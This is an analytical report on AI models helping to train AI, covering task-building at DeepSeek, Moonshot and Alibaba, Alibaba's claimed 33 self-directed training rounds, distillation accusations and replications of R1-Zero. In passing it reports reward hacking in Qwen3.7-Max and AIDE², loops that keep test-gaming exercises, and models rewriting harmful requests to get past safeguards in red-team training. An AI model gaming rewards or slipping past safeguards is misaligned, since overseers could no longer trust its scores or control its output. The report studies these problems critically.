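V3.2's software repair tasks are the most closely tied to the real world. People wrote the programs, reported the faults and fixed them. The tests came from the same GitHub records, and their results do not depend on any model's opinion. V3.2 only helped select the cases and set up the software.

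In the newer coding tasks for V4.1-Flash, people still wrote the original project, but an agent may now choose what to change and what the tests should cover. Running the code shows whether a solution passes the tests, but not whether the tests check the right thing. Inspecting the tasks and attempting them repeatedly can reveal many mistakes, but DeepSeek gives no error rate for the finished tasks.

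The general tasks also use human material in other ways. K2's simulated tools include thousands that people had built, and V3.2's travel data came at least partly from the web. For K2's safety training, people wrote the first harmful requests, on subjects such as violence and fraud. One model then rewrote them to get past K2's safeguards, and another judged whether the rewritten requests had worked. DeepSeek's employees and partners contribute by using its model for their own work, which takes less effort than designing tasks and reveals problems that a task writer might not think of.

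In the flight example, a model working without such material may invent a generous refund policy along with the airline, then write a checker that enforces it. An agent trained in this environment would learn to promise refunds that real airlines refuse, and nothing in the environment would reveal the mistake.

In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such defects matter. They built 112,686 office tasks for 612 occupations from real and synthetic files. In one kind of defect, a price summary gives a discount that doesn't match the quantities in the other documents. A model asked to choose a supplier then has to guess which figure is right, and a student model trained on its work also learns to guess.

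To prevent this, the researchers planned which facts each task needed and which file should contain them. One model then attempted the task without seeing the plan, and another fixed any problem that made the task impossible. It might add a missing freight charge, for example, but it would not compare the costs for the solver.

Planning and repair together raised the trained model's Elo rating by 81 points, enough to win about 61 percent of direct comparisons. Using a stronger teacher to demonstrate the same tasks added 235 points, enough to win about 79 percent. In this experiment, the quality of the environments mattered, but less than the ability of the model demonstrating the tasks. The researchers trained Qwen models by imitation rather than RL, so the figures may not apply to DeepSeek's training.

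DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard agent tests but still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Much of that knowledge has to come from base training, which suggests another limit on what practice environments can teach.

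## Models that run their own training experiments

V4.1-Flash builds practice tasks, but DeepSeek's engineers still decide which skills need more practice, start the training run and read the scores. A model that runs its own experiments handles these steps too.

Suppose a model often gets dates wrong in spreadsheets. If it only supplies data, an engineer notices the problem and asks it for 10,000 exercises on dates. If it runs the experiments, it has to find the weakness in the test results, guess at the cause, write the exercises, train a copy of the model on them, test the copy, and decide whether to keep the change. A mistake in supplying data spoils some exercises, but a model that runs experiments can misdirect the next ten rounds, for example by taking a lucky score for a real gain.

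Of the three developers, only Alibaba has announced that a model did all of this for the company's flagship.

### Alibaba's 33 rounds

At Apsara, its annual cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou, Alibaba announced on 22 September 2026 that Qwen3.8-Max had run training experiments. According to IT168's account of the announcement, the model spent more than a month building training pipelines, constructing training data, designing experiments and locating faults, and completed 33 "effective" rounds with "zero participation" by humans. Blanco (2026), in *Qwen de Alibaba se entrenó solo 33 veces sin humanos*, reports that Alibaba Cloud's press release, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*, lists much the same work, including pipeline design, data validation, repeated experiments and error diagnosis.

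Alibaba calls this recursive self-improvement. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it at the conference as a loop in which a model uses real feedback to find its own shortcomings, designs experiments, builds data and evaluates the results (李, 2026, *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*).

Alibaba has not explained what a round consisted of. Thirty-three rounds in a little over a month is about one a day, and a day is far too short to train a base model with 2.4 trillion parameters, so each round was probably a short post-training run or an experiment on a smaller model. The word "effective" suggests that other rounds failed, but Alibaba does not say how many. Thirty-three successes in 40 attempts would indicate good judgement, while 33 in 4,000 would look more like blind search.

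Liu Dayiheng, who made his first public appearance as head of Qwen at the conference, was more cautious than the headline. He said self-improvement had only "initially" entered model training, inference and the joint design of chips and models, according to 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). The same article describes human participation as "almost" zero. The remaining participation might still contribute a great deal to the result if a person occasionally rejects the model's worst ideas, rather than just restarting a crashed run once a week.

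Liu also said that adding parameters is still one of the main ways to make models more capable. Alibaba plans to give Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so it isn't relying on self-improvement alone.

It is also unclear whether the model changed its own weights. 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (2026), a survey of Chinese work on self-improvement, concludes that no Chinese developer has yet dared to let AI rewrite an underlying model's weights. This is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's account, because every training run changes weights. The survey's conclusion may apply only to base models, while the 33 rounds were post-training. Or the rounds may have produced data and settings that engineers then used in an ordinary training run. An earlier 雷峰网 article, *云栖大会观察*, says the model's work kept the model updating over the month, which slightly favours the first explanation.

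### The rise from 40 to 45

The outside evidence is that Qwen3.8-Max rose from 40 to 45 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, compiles from the results of many tests. That score put it ahead of every other Chinese model at the time, according to 李, and seventh in the world, according to 字母榜.

Blanco distinguishes the score, which Alibaba didn't produce, from the explanation for it, which only Alibaba vouches for. The two scores are also for different versions of the model. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, and the score of 45 is for an updated version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, released on 2 September.

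Those dates are 30 days apart, so the experiments, which lasted more than a month, must have begun before the launch or continued after the update. The August version may already have included results from any earlier rounds, and any later rounds came too late to affect the score. Some of the 33 rounds may therefore not have contributed to the 5 points.

TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) describes the snapshot as post-trained for coding and office tasks and doesn't mention self-improvement. It reports that the model's score on CodeArena's front-end ranking rose by 22 points to 1,691, the highest on the list. Three weeks later, Alibaba credited the rise on the Intelligence Index to self-improvement together with "post-training and other" techniques, but it has never said how much each contributed.

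New post-training can produce a large gain within months without any such loop. On 31 July DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same architecture and size as the April preview, and said it had only redone the post-training. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek V4正式版来了* (2026), the update scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The April preview of the much larger V4-Pro had scored 67.9 on version 2.0 of that test. The test versions differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is wide enough to show that a 5-point rise needs no unusual explanation.

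Alibaba has not published a comparison that measures what the 33 rounds added. It could make one by training a second version of the August model with the same computing power, but with engineers choosing the data and experiments. The difference between the two versions would be the model's contribution as an experimenter.

### The goal, the tests and the budget

All accounts of the 33 rounds start after someone had decided what the model should try to improve. Alibaba does not say who decided this, who chose the tests used to judge whether a round was effective, or how many chips the model could use.

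In Alibaba's other demonstrations, where more is known about the starting conditions, people set the goal by giving the model a paper to reproduce, a chip to program or a circuit specification. 雷峰网 reports that nobody intervened between rounds of the circuit experiment. "Zero participation" may also mean that nobody intervened between the 33 rounds, which would still leave people to choose the objective and decide whether the result was good enough to release.

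The choice of tests matters most for interpreting the result. If the model could see the questions it would later face, it could write training exercises that closely resemble them, and its score would rise much faster than its general ability. This could happen without deliberate cheating, because a loop that keeps whatever raises the score will keep such exercises. Alibaba has encountered this problem, flagging about 12 percent of the training attempts it monitored for Qwen3.7-Max as reward hacking.

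Developers commonly keep some tests out of the system's reach as a precaution. AIDE², an automated research system, ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. Hidden tests reduced its reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026). Alibaba hasn't said whether it kept any tests hidden from Qwen3.8-Max. The Intelligence Index comes from outside the company, which helps, but a developer can still train for the kinds of tasks it contains.

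雷峰网 quotes Tang Jie, chief scientist of the rival Chinese developer Zhipu, as saying that the main difficulty in self-training is getting a model to judge reliably when to stop, when to correct itself and how to assess the results. Zhipu plans to make its next generation, GLM-6.0, "fully self-trained", so Tang has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Without knowing the budget, readers also cannot tell whether the model did the work well. A model that matches a team of engineers but uses a hundred times as many chips saves their salaries but wastes hardware. It might still be worth using if the chips were idle or engineers were scarce, but it would not be a better researcher than the engineers.

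### The paper reproduction in August

Alibaba had already shown Qwen3.8-Max running training experiments when it launched the model in August. That demonstration is easy to confuse with the later announcement because both involve the number 33, but the August demonstration was much smaller and did not train Qwen3.8-Max.

*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* is a research paper about choosing examples for training a model to reason. Qwen3.8-Max received the paper without any starter code. Over about five days and 125 hours of computing time, it wrote 7,600 lines of code and launched 33 training jobs, The Decoder reports. It reproduced all six of the paper's main results, then tested 18 ideas of its own in four rounds and found one that did better than the paper's method.

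If the jobs ran one after another, each took less than four hours, so the models they trained must have been small. Their low scores also suggest this. The paper's method reached 49.58 percent on AIME 2024, and the best of the new ideas reached 52.29 percent. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model had scored 85.7 percent on the same contest a year earlier.

The improvement of 2.7 points amounts to less than one question, since AIME 2024 has only 30. Both percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 480, which suggests that each trained model tried each question 16 times. On that assumption, the paper's method gave 238 correct answers and the new one 251, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

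Picking the best of many attempts makes this worse. Suppose all 18 ideas had no effect, and chance moved each score up or down with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best would still come out about 2.7 points ahead on average. Repeating the winning experiment and testing it on new questions would show whether the gain was real.

The reproduction is better evidence of ability than the improvement. To get six published results from a description alone, the model had to fill in missing details, write working training code and notice when something had gone wrong. According to Blanco, the reproduced results included a 7.7 percent gain on AIME over choosing the training examples at random. But in a reproduction, the model can compare its numbers with the paper's and keep looking for mistakes until they agree, which it could not do in the 33 rounds because nobody knew the right result in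 advance.

Alibaba gave two more examples at the launch. In the first, the model spent 16 days building a command-line agent framework called oh-my-cli, starting from an empty repository. By 30 July the repository had 265 recorded changes and 151 issues, and no human had edited or approved anything in it. According to Alibaba (2026), the model chose what to change next based on user feedback, common programming practice and its own tests. In the second, the model outperformed human entrants in a 526-team contest to identify what customers want, using the messages and pictures they send.

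Alibaba's launch post, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the model "self-evolves through feedback loops". In the case of oh-my-cli, the program around the model evolved, but the model's weights stayed the same. A better framework can help the same model complete more tasks, and anyone can inspect this one because its code is public.

### Kernels, inference and a circuit

Alibaba has also had its models speed up the software that models run on. These tasks are easier to automate than training experiments, which may take hours or days and often give ambiguous results. A test can quickly show whether a new version of a kernel, one of the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip, gives the right output and how fast it runs.

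The first of these runs came in May 2026. Alibaba Cloud reports that engineers gave Qwen3.7-Max a task brief and placed it on the Zhenwu M890, an Alibaba chip it had not encountered in training. The model worked for about 35 hours and made 1,158 tool calls. It identified the slow parts of the code and rewrote them until the code ran ten times as fast, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max agent model to tackle complex AI workflows* (2026).

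The tenfold figure is a geometric mean, the usual way of averaging speedups. For example, speedups of 5 and 20 times average to √(5 × 20), or 10. The significance of a tenfold speedup depends on the starting code. A specialist can routinely make a rough first version ten times as fast, but the same gain on code that specialists have already tuned would be extraordinary.

The September announcement added two runs by Qwen3.8-Max:

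| Task | What the model received | Time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Qwen3.8-Flash on a new chip | An existing inference framework, SGLang, and a chip it had not seen before | 56 hours | 96% more text per second from each running copy |
| Designing a circuit | The specification of one module, without reference code or tests | Over 60 hours | 42% less area, 29% fewer standard cells, 59.5% less estimated power |

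Inference means running a finished model, and a framework such as SGLang schedules requests and manages memory while the model runs. The chip in the first task came from T-Head, Alibaba's semiconductor unit. Qwen3.8-Flash also had a new architecture, so the framework needed changes for both the chip and the model. 雷峰网 reports that the 96 percent gain applies to everyday conversation, and other uses may have gained less.

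The circuit was a network-on-chip module, which carries data between different parts of a processor. Qwen3.8-Max wrote the description of the circuit, verified it and produced the physical layout, calling chip-design software more than 10,000 times. It had no ready-made tests for the module, so it had to work out for itself how to verify the design. The percentages compare the result with an earlier design, but Alibaba doesn't say whether an engineer or the model made it. A 42 percent improvement over the model's own first draft would mean much less than the same improvement over an engineer's design.

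Faster inference can speed up training too, because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating rollouts. If generation takes 70 percent of each training step and updating the weights takes the other 30, generating 96 percent faster cuts a step to 0.3 + 0.7 / 1.96, or about 0.66 of its former time. The same chips can then complete about one and a half times as many steps, so the developer can run more experiments. Faster inference doesn't improve the data, rewards or tasks, however, so what the developer learns from those experiments still depends on who designs them.

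Alibaba reported a much larger saving at the same conference but did not credit it to self-improvement. It said the architecture of Qwen3.8-Flash cut training costs by almost 90 percent. IT168 attributes the saving to changes in the model's attention mechanism and in how information passes between its layers.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the American laboratories

DeepSeek has not announced anything like the 33 rounds, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, places self-improvement further in the future. According to 凤凰网科技, he compares the path to general AI to a staircase, in which language models were the first step, written-out reasoning was last year's, and agents are this year's. He expects continual learning next, and only then a "singularity" of self-iteration, along with robots and other physical AI.

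Liang uses "continual learning" to mean that a model should accumulate experience over a long period, as a person does, instead of needing the full background each time it works. An engineer who has run 200 experiments remembers which ideas failed and has some sense of why, while a model whose weights don't change between tasks has only its notes and whatever fits into its context. Liang says that AI already has taste and intuition and lacks only the ability to keep learning. If he is right, a model could run experiments for a month and start the next month with little more skill at running them.

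DeepSeek's published work covers parts of the loop. 雷峰网 reports that DeepSeek has begun to explore having AI write TileLang, a programming language for creating kernels with much less code. DeepSeek Harness, its open-source agent framework, consists of interchangeable plugins, so an agent can replace a component while it is running and restore the old one if the change fails. In October DeepSeek introduced DeepEvolve, an agent that makes forecasts and extracts reusable forecasting skills from its past attempts. 雷峰网 treats the Harness, DeepEvolve and the DSec sandboxes as steps towards self-improvement. But the Harness plugins change the tools around a model, and DeepSeek hasn't said that a model chooses what DeepSeek's next flagship trains on.

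Moonshot's clearest example is still the early version of K3 that did most of the kernel optimisation late in K3's development. 雷峰网 adds that an agent now monitors Moonshot's training cluster. Large training runs sometimes fail when an update to the weights is so big that it ruins what the model has learned, and engineers used to get up at night to restart them. The agent detects the problem, picks the most suitable of 26 recovery plans drawn from past failures, and returns the run to an earlier state. It does the work of the engineer on call, but the research team still decides what the run is for.

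American laboratories disclose similar work, in some cases with a clearer basis for comparison. Anthropic has repeatedly asked its Claude models to speed up code that trains a small model. Last year's Claude made the code 3 times as fast and the latest one 52 times, while a human researcher typically manages about 4 times in half a day, according to 雷峰网. Alibaba's account has no such human comparison, although Anthropic's task is much narrower than improving a flagship model. Anthropic has also reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, as 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic宣告「递归自我提升」时代到来，LLM如何实现自我进化* (2026). OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and used its attacks as training data, after which GPT-5.6 failed about one-sixth as often on the hardest attacks as a model from four months earlier. OpenAI also has an index of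 how well its models can contribute to AI research, including debugging research systems, tuning kernels and running training experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 percent, but 虎嗅网 points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights.

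## What the reports leave out and what outsiders have checked

Outsiders cannot judge OpenAI's index without its task list, and much of what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish is similarly hard to judge. All three explain their methods at length but give much less detail on how much text their models wrote, how many people corrected it and how many chips the work took, so it is hard to tell how much an earlier model contributed to a later one.

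### Three reports compared

*DeepSeek-V4* is DeepSeek's fullest recent account, and the company used the same post-training methods for V4.1-Flash. Moonshot's fullest recent account is the 47-page report on K3. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report, so the Alibaba column describes Qwen3, from 2025.

| | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-training tokens | 32 trillion (Flash), 33 trillion (Pro) | About 36 trillion | Not disclosed |
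| Model-written text | No share given | "Trillions" of tokens, from named Qwen2.5 models | Collection methods described, data withheld |
| Judges in reinforcement learning | The model itself, using rubrics | Fixed rules, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a reward model trained on human preferences | Not fully public |
| Practice tasks | Fields named, no counts | 3,995 checkable questions, then over 20 kinds of task | 51.2 million sandboxes from 1.5 million software images |
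| Computing | Training settings, no chip-hours | Chip-hours for one small-model experiment | No chip count, chip type or chip-hours |

In its analysis of *Kimi K3*, Tencent Tech points out that token and chip figures are missing. 许 (2026) gives the sandbox figures in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* and adds that Moonshot has not published all of the training data, the reward models or the training pipeline. Moonshot used each image, a template with an operating system and software already installed, for 34 sandboxes on average. K3 therefore practised in very varied software, but the figures don't show who designed the tasks or how many had faulty checks.

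DeepSeek's page on V4's base-training data lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers. It also mentions "agentic data", which DeepSeek added late in base training to improve coding. Such data records an agent using tools and usually comes from a model, but DeepSeek doesn't name one or say how much of this data it used.

The developers used to disclose more on several of these points. Moonshot reported training *Kimi K2* on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 and the number of agent tasks of each type for V3.2. Such figures became scarcer over the same period that the models took over more of the judging and task-building, which made the figures more relevant.

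The missing token total for K3 has a practical consequence. Base training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) for each active parameter and each token. For V4-Pro, that gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and for K2, with 32 billion active parameters, about 3.0 × 10²⁴. For K3, a reader has to guess. If Moonshot used no more text than for K2, the result is about 9.7 × 10²⁴. If it used 45 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4.1-Flash, the result is about 2.8 × 10²⁵. Moonshot may therefore have spent anything from three to nine times as much computation on K3 as on K2, on top of the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency it reports. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of this extra computation from that of better data, let alone find the part that came from earlier Kimi models.

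Tencent Tech thinks Moonshot's resources are similar to DeepSeek's, with the equivalent of several thousand Nvidia Hopper chips but no large stock of the newer GB200 systems. It inferred this from the state of the Chinese market, and Moonshot has not confirmed it.

Prompts also matter, because they shape everything a model produces when it writes or grades training data. DeepSeek published V4's format for tool calls and the instruction that switches on its highest level of reasoning effort, both of which help people use the finished model. But its description of V4 as a judge includes neither the rubrics nor the grading instructions. Readers can see that K2's general rubrics favour confident answers because Moonshot published them, but they can't check V4's rubrics for a similar bias.

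The amount of human work is just as hard to measure. DeepSeek calls V4's annotations "minimal" without saying how many there were, and Alibaba doesn't say how many of Qwen3's starting solutions its annotators had to judge. Even a small number could matter a great deal, since a few thousand expert judgments may set the standard a model applies to millions of answers.

### What a release lets outsiders test

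Besides K3's weights, Moonshot published six engineering repositories under permissive licences, according to the outside notes on *Kimi K3*. The repositories include the software for the sandboxes and for spreading the experts over many chips. Anyone with enough hardware can use the weights to confirm the model's size and structure and repeat its tests. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot released its method of collecting the training data but not the data itself.

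Some claims about self-improvement are therefore easy to test and others impossible. K3 wrote MiniTriton, a small compiler that turns code into programs for graphics chips. Moonshot AI reports that MiniTriton matches or beats the established compiler Triton on the benchmarks it supports, and the code is public, so outsiders can run both compilers and compare them. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 also cut the running time of DeepSeek's sparse-attention kernel by 55.1 percent. Outsiders can download the model, give it the same kernel and measure how much faster it makes it.

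Moonshot's statement that an early K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation concerns work inside the company, so checking it would require the record of changes to Moonshot's code, including who or what made each one and how many the engineers rejected. The public kernel test makes the statement plausible because it measures how well a model does such work, but it doesn't measure how much of the team's work the model did.

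Moonshot says its sandbox system can restore a paused sandbox in as little as 49 milliseconds, and anyone can check this by timing the released software. However, outsiders can't check how many sandboxes Moonshot created during training.

### Whose model was the teacher?

According to genaiassembling, K3's nine specialist teachers were "all built in-house", and DeepSeek trained V4's specialists itself. But a teacher built in-house may have been trained on the output of another company's model. If a developer fine-tunes a coding specialist on answers from Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and then uses that specialist to train its next flagship, the flagship may gain some of Claude's ability. The technical report could still accurately describe every teacher as the developer's own.

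OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee, OpenAI said that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Anthropic published more specific accusations that month. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and went through services that resell access.

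A larger accusation followed in June, this time against Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter to two US senators, described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might make.

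Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, so it has a reason to stress how much the companies depend on American models.

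Even if the attribution is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show what the companies did with them. Developers routinely test rival models, and a benchmark with 500 software tasks, 50 model calls per task and four repetitions takes 100,000 exchanges, not far short of the DeepSeek total. But some of the requests Anthropic describes are hard to explain as testing. DeepSeek's accounts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. That produces the kind of example DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Anthropic reports that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

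R1's fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek's alleged exchanges number less than a fifth of that, Moonshot's more than four times that, and Alibaba's about 36 times that. But even Alibaba's total is tiny for base training. At the average length of R1's examples, its 28.8 million answers would contain about 154 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3. Agent work also uses up exchanges quickly, because each step may need its own. At 50 steps per attempt, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would cover 68,000 attempts, which is still comparable to the tens of thousands of examples its simulated tools produced for K2.

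Exchanges used for grading could have a disproportionate effect. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, as a reward model would. In V4's training, DeepSeek's own model scores the answers after learning from a small set of human verdicts. Claude's scores could have added to those verdicts, and 150,000 would be a large addition. Anthropic hasn't shown that DeepSeek used them this way, and *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't mention Claude when describing the grading model.

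DeepSeek almost certainly did not use an American model as the teacher for on-policy distillation, one stage of V4's training, because its version of the method needs more than the text that Claude's online service returns. Any influence from Claude would have had to come earlier, through the examples, tasks or scores used to train the specialist models.

The most direct link between an alleged campaign and a finished model concerns MiniMax. Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing with the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic does not name any DeepSeek or Moonshot model that benefited in its post. The dates of Alibaba's alleged campaign show only that the company could have used the results in Qwen3.8-Max, which came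 out in August.

### The replies

Alibaba had not answered requests for comment when AsiaOne and the Chinese newspaper Global Times published their articles. In the Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian regards the accusation as an attempt to hold China back and says that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission. Tian's defence may bear on whether the practice is fair, but it doesn't establish whether Qwen learned from Claude.

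DeepSeek has given a fuller answer about R1. According to Scientific American, it told the referees of its Nature paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of base training.

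This answer applies to R1 and its base model, and came before Anthropic's accusations. The question is also hard to settle by examining a model. Soon after its release in December 2024, for example, DeepSeek-V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT. That could result from deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers or from ordinary web pages where people had pasted them.

No large model trained on recent web text is completely independent of other companies' models, because they generated some of that text. DeepSeek's filters for V4 and V4.1-Flash should remove some of it, but not all. It is easier to test the weaker claim that the methods work without a stronger outside model as teacher.

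### Repeating R1-Zero

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the Nature paper, used this kind of evidence to assess DeepSeek's denial. He told Scientific American that he could not be certain DeepSeek had avoided using OpenAI's outputs, but that other laboratories' replications suggested it did not need them.

The cheapest replication appeared within days of R1, when Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero. It trains a small model on Countdown, a number game in which the model might have to make 49 from 4, 6 and 25 (25 + 4 × 6). A program checks the arithmetic. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to try combinations and check its results without seeing example solutions, while a 0.5-billion-parameter version only guessed. TinyZero confirmed the mechanism but not R1-Zero's scores, because Countdown is much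 narrower than contest mathematics.

Other teams ran larger replications to try to match those scores. DeepSeek had applied its R1-Zero method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B as a comparison for its distilled models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu et al., 2025) and *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) started from the same public weights and released their code and data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) used a smaller Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

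| Project | Starting model | Reported cost or length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Under $30 | Learned to search for and check Countdown answers |
| Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 hours on 8 A100 chips | 43.3% on AIME 2024 |
| DeepSeek's own run | Qwen2.5-32B | Over 10,000 steps | 47.0% on AIME 2024 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | A tenth of DeepSeek's steps | 48.1% on AIME 2024 |
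| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Half of DeepSeek's steps | 50% on AIME 2024 |

Step counts are only a rough guide to the computing used, because the number of answers per step can vary. Still, two independent teams matched DeepSeek's score, and neither gave its model solutions written by a stronger model.

The DAPO team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, first tried standard GRPO and reached only 30 percent. It suspected that the R1 report had left out important details, and it needed several changes to close the gap. The largest single gain, from 42 to 50 percent, came from discarding questions on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and drawing new ones until each batch was full.

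The team also changed GRPO's limit on how far a batch can move the model, raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaving the lower one alone. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so unusual but useful steps become more likely only slowly. None of these changes is complicated, but someone who had only DeepSeek's January 2025 report would have had to discover them.

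Open-Reasoner-Zero instead used PPO, GRPO's predecessor, without the term that keeps the model close to a reference copy. It did at least as well as DeepSeek's run, so R1-Zero's results don't seem to depend on GRPO. Both runs used a capable base model, many questions and a reliable check of the answers.

All these projects started with Qwen models, which seriously complicates their results. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models did not improve in the same way. The researchers attribute the Qwen model's gain to a useful habit it already had, reasoning in computer code, which almost any reinforcement learning made more frequent.

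Alibaba has not published the text Qwen learned that habit from, so the replications can't show that base training was free of other companies' outputs. They show that a model can learn to reason after base training without an outside teacher, which supports only part of Tunstall's argument.

Ai2, an American non-profit institute, made a stricter test possible in late 2025 with Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data anyone can download. The family includes a 7-billion-parameter version trained the way R1-Zero was. Other developers' models also generated some of Olmo 3's data, but researchers can find that text, remove it and retrain.

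Hugging Face's Open-R1 project repeated a different part of DeepSeek's work, the distilled small models. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 350,000 of R1's solutions. The resulting model scored 52.7 percent on AIME 2024, against 51.3 percent for DeepSeek's own model of that size. This confirms that R1's solutions are good training data, but because R1 wrote them, the result isn't evidence of how R1 itself learned.

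### Repeating the agent training

Agent training is harder to repeat because it needs working environments as well as questions. In July 2025, the Agentica project and the company Together AI trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software-repair tasks, less than a fifth of the number DeepSeek used for V3.2. The run took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours. That would cost about $18,000 at the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed for R1. The trained model, DeepSWE-Preview, solved 42.2 percent of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, with one attempt at each.

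Outsiders have worked on separate parts of the newer methods. Nvidia used GPT-5.5 to judge its proof-writing model, so it did not test whether a developer's own model could do the judging. The K2-Horizon developers built simulated tools much like Moonshot's. To reproduce how V4.1-Flash learned to build tasks, a team would also need DeepSeek's criteria for a serious flaw and the work records that supplied many of the ideas.

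If a university followed V4's recipe exactly and got the same scores, it would show that the recipe works, but DeepSeek could still have reached its own scores with additional data that its report omits. To rule this out, an inspector would need DeepSeek's actual training data, its logs and the intermediate versions of the model. The R1 referees obtained more detail about the data, but they did not watch or repeat the original training run.

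With Alibaba's 33 rounds of self-improvement, outsiders cannot even attempt a replication, because Alibaba has not explained what the model did in a round.

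## Whether this is AI improving AI

Alibaba describes its 33 rounds as recursive self-improvement, while other people use the phrase for almost any training on a model's output. The British mathematician Jack Good described the idea in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine keeps improving itself and soon far surpasses human intelligence (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*). DeepSeek's R1 did learn from text that another model had written, but it was nothing like the machine Good described.

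### Four degrees of self-improvement

It helps to separate four things that people mean by the phrase:

1. Reuse: a model's outputs train a model, while people plan and run everything else.
2. Automation: models replace people at most steps of one round of training.
3. Direction: models choose what to try next and run the rounds.
4. Compounding: each round makes the next one faster or its gain larger.

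Good had compounding improvement in mind. That doesn't strictly require models to direct the research, since engineers might work faster each round with better models while still making the decisions themselves.

| Practice | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1's training | Reuse | Models wrote most of the reasoning, but people chose the questions, filters and stages |
| Kimi K2's simulated environments | Automation of data-making only | Models invented tools, played customers and judged attempts, but people ran the rest of the training |
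| DeepSeek-V4's judge | Automation of scoring only | The model scores its own attempts, using rubrics and a small number of human annotations |
| Qwen3.8-Max's 33 rounds | Direction, by Alibaba's account | The model designed and ran experiments, but Alibaba hasn't said who set the goal, the tests or the budget |

V4.1-Flash comes closer than K2 or V4 to automating a whole round, because its pipelines produce the tasks and the checks as well as the attempts. DeepSeek's engineers still decide what to train on.

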